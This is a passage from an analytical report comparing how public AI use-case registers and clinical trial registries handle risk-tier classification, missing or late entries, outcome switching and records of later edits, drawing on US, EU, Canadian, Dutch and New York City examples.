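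Homeland Security's changes in July 2026 are more troubling. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the answers about its safeguards. The department did give readers a reason they could dispute when it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition, describing the database as an advanced search function. It also moved one airport security tool up to high-impact.

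A register can include explanations for downgrades. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, for example, has a column for justifying why a use is not high-impact. Such a column helps only if the answers are specific. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained to FedScoop that the health department's justifications were only two sentences long.

### New York City's hiring law

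New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, lets private employers decide whether the law covers them. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers only automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, which under the city's rules means that the tool's output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that concludes its tool falls short of this test does not have to tell anyone.

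In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers had no such tool, used one that they considered outside the law, or had broken the law, an ambiguity they call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and regulators often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to it, so the published audits probably make these tools look fairer than they are overall.

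In a December 2025 audit of New York City's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller rechecked 32 companies that the city's consumer and worker protection department had already reviewed. The department had found one violation, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These remain potential because an employer could still argue that its tool was outside the law. Even so, the gap shows how much the result of a check depends on who does it. In the earlier incentive model, this means the city's chance of detecting a wrong claim was much lower than its number of inspections suggested.

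The fines are also small unless the city counts every day of a violation. They are at most 500 dollars for a first violation and 1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. If an audit costs 10,000 dollars, a single 500-dollar fine would never make the audit cheaper. Thirty days of maximum fines would total 44,000 dollars, and an employer would then save money by complying if the chance of detection exceeded 23%.

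### Canada's self-scored assessment

Canada's federal government replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that automates administrative decisions completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, that places the system in one of four levels:

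| Level | Score | Minimum peer review |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None |
| II | 26–50% | One expert |
| III | 51–75% | One expert |
| IV | Above 75% | Two experts |

The questionnaire also scores the department's safeguards. If they receive at least 80% of the available points, the risk score falls by 15%. A score of 28% would then drop to 23.8%, moving the system from Level II to Level I. A score of 55% would drop to 46.75%, moving the system from Level III to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision.

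Unlike a single label, a score lets two people compare their answers question by question and find where they disagree, and a department cannot choose a low level without giving answers that support it. However, the department still writes the answers, and overly favourable ones can exempt a system from peer review, much as a mistaken quick scan could remove later checks in the Netherlands. The department also chooses the expert reviewer, who may be a government employee or a contractor. Peer review is therefore a useful check on systems that departments have already placed in Level II or above, but a weak check on the placement itself.

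### Classifying systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so researchers have had to classify systems in advance. In 2023 appliedAI, a German AI initiative, published a study that classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the remaining 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

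The most important difference between the draft and the final Act is the Article 6(3) exemption, which may settle some of the unclear cases but also requires new judgements. The appliedAI sample was not random, so its percentages do not estimate the share of high-risk systems in Europe.

The study assessed each system only once, so it does not show how often two assessors would disagree. The Dutch organisations put their fingerprint systems in three different tiers, which suggests that disagreement could be common, although they may have used the systems differently. A proper test would have several trained people independently classify each system from the same case files.

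Such a test should not report only the percentage of systems on which the assessors agree. Suppose two assessors each classify 100 systems and each call ten high-risk, but only five systems are on both lists. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither called high-risk, which makes 90%. That sounds reassuring, but most systems are low-risk, so assessors who handed out their labels at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

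*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 15 systems that at least one assessor called high-risk, they agreed on only a third.

A low kappa would limit enforcement. If trained assessors with nothing to gain often disagree about a type of system, an authority cannot fairly treat every disagreement with an agency's rating as a false entry. It could still penalise an agency for getting the facts wrong, such as how often staff override the system, and it could clarify the rule where assessors disagree on the same facts.

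### Strategy, confusion and ignorance

The cases differ in how well the evidence supports each of the three causes of a wrong tier.

| Case | Most likely cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California corrections department's first "no" | Confusion, or ignorance in the office that answered | The law covers statistical scores as well as AI, and a "yes" brought few duties beyond reporting |
| California employment department's first "no" | Possibly strategy | It treats its fraud detection methods as confidential |
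| California's withdrawn reports | Confusion | Most of the original errors were towards the higher tier |
| Federal "principal basis" exemptions | Confusion and strategy | The phrase is vague, and an exemption saves work |
| Federal labels removed around the April deadline | Mixed | The timing suggests strategy, but some original labels look too high |
| New York employers without a published audit | Unknown | Employers do not have to record a decision that the law does not apply |
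| appliedAI's unclear systems | Confusion | The classifiers had no stake in the result |

The corrections department almost certainly knew about COMPAS, because state regulations require its use. But information officers were responsible for the answers, and they may not have thought of a decade-old statistical questionnaire as an automated decision system. The Small Business Administration made a similar mistake when it asked only its information office about AI.

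Ignorance is rare in the table partly because a second judgement needs a system to judge, and an office that does not know its software contains AI cannot identify one for the assessor. Some of the New York employers may be in this position, since a recruitment product can score applicants without the employer having asked for it.

Researchers could already use the federal inventory to help tell whether agencies mislabel uses out of confusion or strategy, because it records each use's stage and label. Deployed uses need safeguards immediately and uses still in development do not, so a higher rate of exemptions among deployed uses would point to strategy. Researchers would need to read the descriptions to find similar uses to compare.

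## Missing, late and incomplete entries in trial registries

Trial registries have let researchers calculate how often sponsors met a reporting duty on time, which AI registers rarely allow.

### Useless answers in mandatory fields

In one of the first large counts, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, registry staff members Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) compared the records of 20 May and 11 October 2005, shortly before and after medical journals began to insist on registration. A 1997 law already required companies to name the treatment they were testing, but it did not specify how informative the entry had to be, and some companies wrote only "investigational drug".

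In May, Merck gave a nonspecific answer of this kind for 120 of its 132 drug trials (91%), GlaxoSmithKline for 53 of 104, Pfizer for 22 of 75 and Lilly for 3 of 96. The other companies in the registry (571 by October) always gave a drug name or a company serial number. Merck corrected all but one of its entries within five months, so it could have given the answers from the start. The nonspecific answers look like company policy rather than carelessness, and Zarin and colleagues note that some firms regarded such details as commercially sensitive.

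The registry's staff rejected records with an empty mandatory field and looked for contradictions, but the law's loose wording limited their power to require a real drug name. A Canadian AI entry that gives only "internal documents" as a system's data would pass the same kind of check. The journal editors were stricter. In ICMJE (2005), they called "investigational drug" a meaningless phrase and announced that their journals would treat a registration with uninformative fields as inadequate.

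AI register staff could search for stock phrases, as Zarin's team did. This takes little effort but catches only the phrases that somebody thinks of. The 2005 search would have missed a company that wrote "antibiotic" instead of the drug's name. Adding the drug's name can also fix a vague drug entry, whereas an AI entry usually has to describe what a system does and how people use it. Trials of teaching programmes are a closer comparison. For *Inadequate description of educational interventions in ongoing randomized controlled trials*, researchers read 150 registered trials and judged that 59% did not adequately describe the content, the method of delivery or the qualifications of the people delivering it.

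Optional fields were less complete. In 2005 companies did not have to state a trial's primary outcome, the main effect it was designed to measure, and they left it blank in 637 of 2,670 new records (24%). Novartis accounted for 231 of those blanks. A register's average completion rate can therefore hide how many of the gaps come from one organisation.

Completed outcome fields were often vague. Zarin's team graded 657 outcome entries from the ten largest drug companies. Only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days, while 17% were as vague as "clinical response". Because these companies left about a third of their outcome fields blank, only around a fifth of their records had a fully usable outcome. One person did the grading, so these shares are uncertain.

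### Results that never arrived

For years after the 2007 law, there was no agreement on how many American sponsors were posting the results it required. Kirillova (2012), in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, found results for 6.8% of all completed trials at the start of 2012, and for 35% of the 634 trials that passed filters meant to pick out those facing the strongest reporting requirements. Neither figure is a compliance rate, because most of the trials in the first group had no duty to report, and one of the filters for the second was a link to a journal article, which the law did not require.

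Another team had estimated that sponsors of 22% of covered trials reported on time. Marin dos Santos and Atallah (2015) recount in *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* that the FDA rejected that figure because of how the team had calculated it.

The detailed 2017 rule clarified the duty to report results, and the first trials under it were due to report in January 2018. The standard study of what followed is *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020), which used monthly downloads of the registry from March 2018 to September 2019. It excluded trials that the law did not cover, trials not yet due and trials with a certificate allowing a delay.

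That left 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted results within the one-year deadline for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and late for another 964, for a total of 63.8%. They had submitted nothing for the remaining 1,523. The median time from completion to reporting was 424 days, 59 days past the limit, and compliance had not improved since July 2018.

EU rules required sponsors to post results for nearly all drug trials on the EU Clinical Trials Register within a year of completion, with a final deadline of 21 December 2016 for overdue results. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found results for 3,601 of the 7,274 trials due to report (49.5%).

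The true reporting rate was probably lower than 49.5%. Of the 11,531 trials marked as finished, 3,392 (29%) had no completion date. The researchers excluded these because they could not tell whether results were due. Sponsors had reported results for only 22% of the undated trials that were otherwise eligible. Counting results as due for all of those trials lowers the overall rate to 41%. Results were probably due for most of them, because about 90% of comparable trials with dates had ended more than a year earlier.

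Some results missing from the register are public elsewhere. Goldacre's team searched by hand for 100 of the unreported trials and found results for 46 in journals and for five in other places, such as conference papers. But a reader would have had to repeat that search for every trial.

### The newest rates

By April 2025, sponsors had posted results for 78% of the 25,691 American trials that were due. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) takes this figure from an independent tracker and describes it as reporting within one year. The figure probably includes late reports, which the tracker labels separately. The rise from 64% in 2019 also doesn't show that sponsors have become more punctual, because those with overdue trials have had several more years to post results.

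The Bennett Institute started its tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publish compliance rates. The institute was still updating the tracker in November 2026.

Europe replaced its trial register under a law that came into force in 2022. The transparency campaigner Till Bruckner led a study of the first 234 trials due to report results in the new register, described in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. The researchers also found 47 "results" documents that left out data on a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some cases they could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients.

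The same 234 entries had more than 99% of the expected registration data, according to STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*. A completion rate based only on that data would have made the registry look almost complete.

The official figure is much better. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, November 2026) reports that results are missing for less than 10% of due trials in the agency's latest data. Some of the difference may come from counting uploaded documents without checking their contents. That can't explain all of it, because even if all 47 defective documents belonged to the 98 trials without results, 51 trials (22%) would still have had no document at all. Sponsors may also have caught up after the study drew attention to them, and the newer figure covers more trials.

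A Polish team's public dashboard gives a different rate from the agency's, and Bruckner suspects that the difference comes from deadline extensions that outsiders cannot see.

| Registry and date | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at all | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, old register, January 2018 | 7,274 | not measured | 49.5% | Goldacre and colleagues |
| US, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% | DeVito and colleagues |
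| US, April 2025 | 25,691 | not given | 78% | Malički and colleagues |
| EU, new registry, 2026 study | 234 | 49.6% | 58.1% | Bruckner |
| EU, new registry, official figure, late 2026 | not given | not given | over 90% | Bruckner |

In July 2026, the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) promised to publish the number of trials with results. The agency then published the share of due trials that had results instead, which was a good choice because the number would have grown every year whether or not sponsors complied. The Dutch target of 1,600 algorithm entries is still a count rather than a share.

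*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues, 2025) found that 13% of 255 brain cancer trials had posted results within 12 months and 82.7% within five years. The study excluded trials without results before calculating these rates, so the 211 trials that reported within five years and the 44 that reported later account for all 255. The 82.7% therefore measures how quickly sponsors reported if they reported at all.

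The same problem affects their finding that five-year reporting rose from 73.6% for trials that ended before 2017 to 95.3% for later ones. The team collected its data in May 2024, so any trial that ended in 2021 and had already reported must have done so within five years.

### Entries made after the start

Sponsors are supposed to register a trial before it begins, because an entry written later may reflect what they have already seen in the data. Malički and colleagues checked 1,091 trials at seven California universities that finished between 2014 and 2017, and found that 64% were registered on time. The share rose from 52% for trials that finished in 2014 to 71% for those that finished in 2017.

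These figures are based on a lenient test. Most records gave only the month, so the researchers accepted any registration made in the month the trial started. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that between 2019 and 2022, as many as 16–18% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health were registered late.

A late entry is not always suspicious. *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* describes a small trial that enrolled its first participant on 30 April 2024 and registered on 15 May, after three more people had joined. The paper attributes this to administrative delays and states that the team had already fixed its protocol and had not looked at any outcome data. The entry was late by the journals' standard, though American law allows 21 days after the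 first enrolment. Readers can weigh the explanation because both dates are public.

The AI register equivalent of a late trial registration is an entry for a system already in use. The people it affects have had no public notice of it, and the agency has a practical reason to choose a risk tier that lets the system keep running. An official who finds before launch that a tool is high-risk can still easily change the design or cancel the contract, but the same finding a year later might mean suspending a service.

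The rules allow some late entries. Under a yearly inventory, an agency can launch a tool just after the deadline and use it for nearly a year before having to list it. Other late entries are breaches, such as the 13 uses that the Department of Homeland Security documented at least a year late. To tell the two apart, a reader needs the dates when use began, when the duty to register began and when the entry was made, none of which a label such as "in operation" provides.

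### Who reports worst, and why

Some of the largest companies had the worst records in early counts of vague drug names, but missing results tend to be more of a problem among smaller sponsors.

In the 2018 European study, commercial sponsors had reported 68.1% of their due trials, while non-commercial sponsors, mostly universities and hospitals, had reported 11.0%. The rate was also higher for larger sponsors, at 77.9% for the quarter of trials whose sponsors ran the most trials and 18.4% for the quarter whose sponsors ran the fewest. DeVito and colleagues found the same two patterns in the United States, where sponsors with many trials had nearly 12 times the odds of complying that small ones had. This does not mean they were 12 times as likely to comply. If small sponsors complied 20% of the time, for example, 12 times the odds would mean that large ones complied about 75% of the time.

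Goldacre and colleagues suggest that universities and small sponsors may not know about the duty to report results or may lack staff to track deadlines. Responsibility can also be unclear, since the university is legally the sponsor but an individual researcher, who may have moved or retired, usually has to post the results. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites a survey published in 2018 in which only 43% of American academic organisations had a policy on registration and 35% had one on reporting results. Califf and colleagues describe interviews with trial staff that identified confusion about the requirements and the submission process as the main difficulty.

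The two kinds of failure seem to have different causes. A few large companies with expert staff withheld particular facts, while many small or academic sponsors neglected to post anything. AI registers may well show the same split. The Dutch municipalities that have published nothing resemble the small sponsors, while a large agency with a legal department is more likely to file every entry on time and word it carefully.

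Results are also missing more often for abandoned trials. Among the California trials that researchers had stopped early, 68% had results in some form within five years, compared with 81% of all trials. An agency can just as easily forget to report an AI pilot it has quietly dropped, although other agencies might learn the most from that pilot.

### What it takes to calculate a rate

Each of these rates is the number of trials that met a duty divided by the number subject to it. The second number is harder to determine, and researchers needed three things to do so.

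Checking whether a trial's results are overdue requires a completion date, so a trial drops out of the calculation if its sponsor leaves the date blank. The date also has to be right. Goldacre's team found three trials with impossible completion years, one of them 2041, and 4,846 trials that had an overall end date but were not yet marked as finished in some countries' entries. A check of safety studies of approved drugs, described in BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026), also relied on sponsors updating their entries promptly.

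Second, they needed a legal definition of covered trials that they could apply using public information. In Europe this was easy because the rule covered almost every trial. In the United States, the registry has no field that marks a trial as covered, so researchers infer it from the phase, the type of product and similar facts. The FDA can consult unpublished documents, so it may reach a different answer for a particular trial.

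The California study shows how much the definition matters. Of its 1,091 trials, only 46% had results in the registry, but the law covered just 92. Sponsors had reported 65 of those 92 late, and nine were still overdue in January 2025. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials without results on the American registry in October 2020, of which only four appeared to fall under American law. Failing to report results for the others may have breached ethical standards, but not that law.

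Third, they needed a list of what was due that did not depend on the sponsor's compliance. The registry provided one for results, because registering a trial at the start creates a public record that its results are still to come. It could not provide one for registration, because unregistered trials do not appear in it. Zarin's team acknowledged in 2005 that it could not judge compliance with the journals' rule without knowing how many trials existed.

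Researchers can fill that gap with ethics committees' files. A 2014 review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that 46% of trials on ethics committees' lists were published in a journal, compared with 54% of those in registries. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if unregistered trials are less likely to be published.

A regulator can also write the list of studies itself. When the FDA approves a drug, it often assigns further studies to the company. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of these drugs, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. The list is unlikely to be the only reason, since these companies also have a product on the market and will deal with the regulator again.

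| What a rate needs | In trial registries | In AI registers |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start and completion dates, though often missing in Europe | Launch date, date the duty began and date of the entry |
| A definition that outsiders can apply | Phase, product and location | Often depends on how much a system influences decisions, which outsiders can rarely see |
| An independent list | Registrations, for results; ethics approvals, for registration | Contracts, software licences or an auditor's survey |

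A register alone can overstate how punctually agencies report, because it omits the systems they never entered. Suppose 100 AI systems should be registered by a certain day, and agencies enter 40 on time, enter 20 late and never enter the other 40. Someone who has only the register would calculate an on-time rate of 67% (40 of 60), when the true rate is 40%. If ten of the late entries also lack a date and are excluded, the apparent rate rises to 80% (40 of 50), even though the record-keeping is worse.

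European sponsors typed their names as free text, so Goldacre's team had to merge variants such as "GSK Ltd" and "GlaxoSmithKline Limited" by hand before it could rank sponsors. Anyone comparing an AI register with a list of contracts would have to do the same, unless both used the same code for each organisation and system.

An AI register could provide the list of systems against which later duties are checked, as trial registries do for trials. If agencies had to create an entry when they signed a contract or began a pilot, a risk assessment due before launch would be visibly missing once the launch date had passed. The list also has to be available to whoever is supposed to act on it. In 2026, one national regulator told Bruckner that it could not identify overdue results in the new European registry, a problem the European Medicines Agency has since fixed.

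## Outcome switching in trials and later edits to AI register entries

A trial's researchers can register it on time and still depart from the entry later or rewrite it. Medical researchers have measured departures by comparing registry entries with the articles that report the trials, and rewrites by comparing successive versions of the entries.

### One result out of twenty

Suppose a company tests a drug against a placebo and registers one primary outcome, the number of heart attacks within a year. The drug makes no difference. But the researchers also measured 20 other outcomes, such as weight, blood pressure and hospital visits, and one of them improved more in the patients who took the drug. They publish an article about that outcome and never mention heart attacks.

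Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the drug affects none of the 20 measures and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one is significant anyway is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Half of these false positives would make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one in the drug's favour is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real measures tend to move together, as weight and blood pressure do, which lowers both figures. But people who read the article will think the researchers ran a single test unless they look up the registry entry.

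Researchers can also switch outcomes without changing the name of the measure. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds of bleeding with the treatment ranged from 23% to 94% of the odds without it. A registry entry that listed only "bleeding" as the outcome would have matched all eight definitions.

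### Registered outcomes and published articles

*Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2009) examined 323 trials reported in leading journals. Mathieu and colleagues could compare outcomes in only 147 (45.5%), because the others had been registered late, vaguely or not at all. In 46 of the 147 (31%), the published primary outcomes differed from the registered ones. They could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these trials, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

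Later estimates are similar. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, most of them clinical trials. The average share of studies with a changed primary outcome was between 29% and 37%, but the results varied so much that a new article of the same kind could find anything from 10% to 68%. Most of the articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed their changes, so the pooled figure includes some changes that were open and reasonable.

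The newest evidence is mixed. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found suspected selective reporting in 138 of 287 trials, and a study of 600 trials that found a high risk of it in only six of the 123 with a registry entry or protocol. The second result is reassuring about those 123 trials, but the other 477 had neither record, so they could not be checked.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, with the registry entry as it stood when the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies.

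The 87% figure is much higher than Mathieu's 31% partly because it includes secondary outcomes. Researchers correctly reported 76% of registered primary outcomes but only 55% of secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. They left out a primary outcome in thirteen trials (19%).

### How the journals responded

The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 (40%). The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* printed 80% of its letters, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted all of theirs online, seven in total.

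All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires authors to disclose changes to outcomes and explain them. Their editors nevertheless gave various reasons for not acting on the letters:

- *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* cited lack of space, although authors had found room for the new outcomes.
- *JAMA* regarded inaccurate registry entries as mainly a problem for the people who run the registries.
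- The *New England Journal of Medicine* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry. This had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.
- *Annals* editors objected that trial plans can turn out to be wrong and need changing. CONSORT allows such changes as long as the article discloses them.

The COMPare team made this kind of change in its own study. It added two measures at the end and stated in the article that it had not planned them.

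In these cases the registry preserved what the researchers had planned, but nobody with authority over the article felt responsible for comparing it with that plan. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* mentions a later experiment in which sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies either. AI registers have the same problem, because no authority seems to be responsible for comparing releases. Journalists and academics made most of the known comparisons between releases of the US inventory.

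### Changes that only old versions reveal

Comparing an article with the current registry entry misses outcome switches when someone has already edited the entry to match. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, therefore retrieved every past version of the entries for 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centres. In 393 (23%), the primary outcome had changed in the registry after the trial began.

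They then compared a random sample of 292 trials with the published articles. In 120 (41%), the article differed from the latest entry. In another 41 (14%), the article matched the latest entry, but the entry had changed since the trial started. Someone who checked only the latest entry would therefore have missed a quarter of the 161 trials with changes. Only two of the 161 articles disclosed a change.

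Frequent edits may have harmless causes. Companies changed the registered outcome in 47% of their trials, compared with 14% for other sponsors. Holst and colleagues think this could mean that companies keep their entries more up to date. Entries on ClinicalTrials.gov also changed more often than those in the German registry, perhaps because they are easier to edit. By the same logic, an AI register whose entries never change may be neglected.

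*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry versions of 54 trials. In 26 (48%), researchers had added, removed, reclassified or substantially redefined a primary outcome. Fifty-one trials had at least one substantive change, mostly made after the researchers had finished collecting data on the main outcome (31 trials) or after publication (19). In 46 of the 51, neither the registry nor the article acknowledged the changes.

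Later edits can make an entry clearer but also move it away from the original plan. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) found that researchers had completely defined only 12.8% of outcomes when they first registered them, but 74.5% in the latest versions. However, a fifth of the original outcomes had disappeared, and a third of those in the latest versions were new.

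The studies' headline figures measure different things:

| Study | Trials | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | 147 | Published primary outcomes that differed from the registered ones | 31% |
| COMPare | 67 | Any undisclosed discrepancy, including in secondary outcomes | 87% |
| Holst and colleagues | 292 | Any change to a primary outcome after the start, including small details | 55% |
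| Holst and colleagues | 292 | Primary outcomes added, dropped or swapped with secondary ones | 23% |
| Forbes and colleagues | 54 | High-impact changes to a primary outcome between registry versions | 48% |

Deciding whether an outcome has really changed also takes judgement. When two members of Holst's team independently compared registry entries with articles, their agreement before discussion was only moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.46). Kappa was 0.81 when they compared two versions of the same entry, probably because successive versions use the same fields and similar wording. Comparing versions of an AI register entry should be similarly manageable, but comparing an entry with what officials actually do will be harder.

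### Positive results before and after registration

If registration prevents researchers from picking their best result, positive findings should become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, tested this on 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

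Twelve of the 25 later trials (48%) found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. The researchers might have built an article around that benefit if they had not named a primary outcome in advance. The share is close to the 40% that chance would produce in the example with 20 measures, although real trials vary in how many outcomes they measure.

The fall from 57% to 8% does not show that registration caused the change, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The institute had also become more directly involved in running its trials.

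Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, some in the early 1990s. Researchers probably registered many of these partway through, which would have constrained them less than registering at the start.

Some other explanations for the fall in the share of trials showing a benefit fit the data poorly. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparisons are not the reason. The fall also remains without the many early trials that measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or artery width, on which it may be easier to show a benefit. Among trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that measured events such as strokes, heart attacks or deaths, about seven of 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

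Other registered trials suggest that registration does not generally have so large an effect. Dechartres, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, analysed 2,823 completed trials with results in the registry. Where sponsors had posted a statistical comparison, 60% of the results were significant. Where they had not, the researchers could calculate one for 929 trials, and 37% of those were significant. Overall, about half were significant, far above the 8% for the heart trials. Most of these trials had industry funding, so they are not a close match for the heart trials, but they show that registered trials can often be positive.

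Registration probably reduced selective reporting in the heart trials, by an unknown amount. AI registers can't be tested in a comparable way, because their entries don't lead to results that could look better by chance. For example, if the number of high-risk labels rose after a government introduced version histories, the cause could be greater honesty, more systems or a new definition of high risk.

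### Edits to AI register entries

Most of the documented edits to AI register entries were made in the United States. FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory* reports that the department removed nine entries in 2024, including a behavioural analytics system and tools that collect and analyse media clips. The department also changed the bureau listed as responsible for several others, and did not respond when asked why. About a week earlier, the White House budget office had published draft guidance telling agencies not to remove retired uses.

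The removals may have been justified. Several of the nine looked like duplicates, and GAO had already found that the department listed some uses that were not AI. But once an entry is gone, a reader can't tell whether it was removed because it was a duplicate, a retired system, a mistake or an embarrassment.

The Transportation Department's inventory listed air traffic staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as using ChatGPT to help write code. FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems* reports that the department removed the reference after FedScoop asked about it, and that the FAA said the entry was "made in error". That may well be true. The entry also stated that the use had been in production for less than a year, so an employee may have reported an informal use as an official one. Either way, someone who consults the inventory later will find neither the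 entry nor the correction.

In July 2026, Homeland Security's border agency erased its answers about safeguards. This did more damage than the withdrawals by California's agencies, for which the state published reasons.

The direction of changes is informative in AI registers, as it is in trials. Brookings found 40 federal label changes between 2024 and 2025, of which 32 (80%) were downgrades. That share is close to the 83% of assessable changes that favoured significant results in Mathieu's study of trials. However, the new federal rules could explain many of the downgrades.

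Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for Dutch or British entries. The Dutch register gives the date an organisation last changed an entry, but the date does not show whether the organisation corrected a spelling mistake or moved the system to a lower category. Cath and Jansen noticed that Amsterdam had removed two entries in 2021, but only because they had seen the earlier list.

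### Which registers keep old versions

Researchers could study changes to trial entries because some registries keep the old versions. Few AI registers offer anything similar.

| Register | Public record of changes |
|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | All past versions, with a tool for comparing them |
| German Clinical Trials Register | Past versions |
| New EU trial registry | No past versions supplied directly |
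| US consolidated AI inventory for 2025 | History of changes to the combined file |
| US National Archives AI inventory | Summaries of updates by year |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Date of an entry's last change |

OMB, the US budget office, publishes its combined *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* on GitHub, which records each change to a file. But agencies also post their own lists, and edits to those appear in the GitHub history only if OMB updates the combined file too. The National Archives (NARA) takes a simpler approach, with links below its inventory that summarise each year's updates. Any agency with a short list could do the same with very little work.

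Outsiders can also build an edit history themselves. *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers* describes software that does this for the new EU trial registry by keeping the old record whenever a user repeats a search. The same method would work for an AI register, but the history would start only with the first saved copy and would miss edits between copies. If an agency lowered a system's risk tier in March and restored it in June, copies saved every January would not show either change.

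Comparing versions has become cheap. Ying and colleagues used language models to compare the outcomes first registered for each trial with those in its latest entry. The models identified 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the added ones, and cost $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. At the higher price, comparing two versions of all 3,611 entries in the US inventory would cost about $6,500.

That estimate assumes that the method works as well on AI entries, which nobody has tested. If each system keeps the same identifier from year to year, a spreadsheet can find changes of tier, because the tier is a fixed field. Language models would be more useful for comparing descriptions, where a few words can decide the tier. For instance, the refugee office's entry for its child safety reports no longer mentioned prioritising them.

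Keeping old versions of an entry helps readers find changes but does not make authors disclose them. ClinicalTrials.gov kept full histories throughout the period Holst's team studied, and almost none of the articles mentioned a change.

### Legitimate changes

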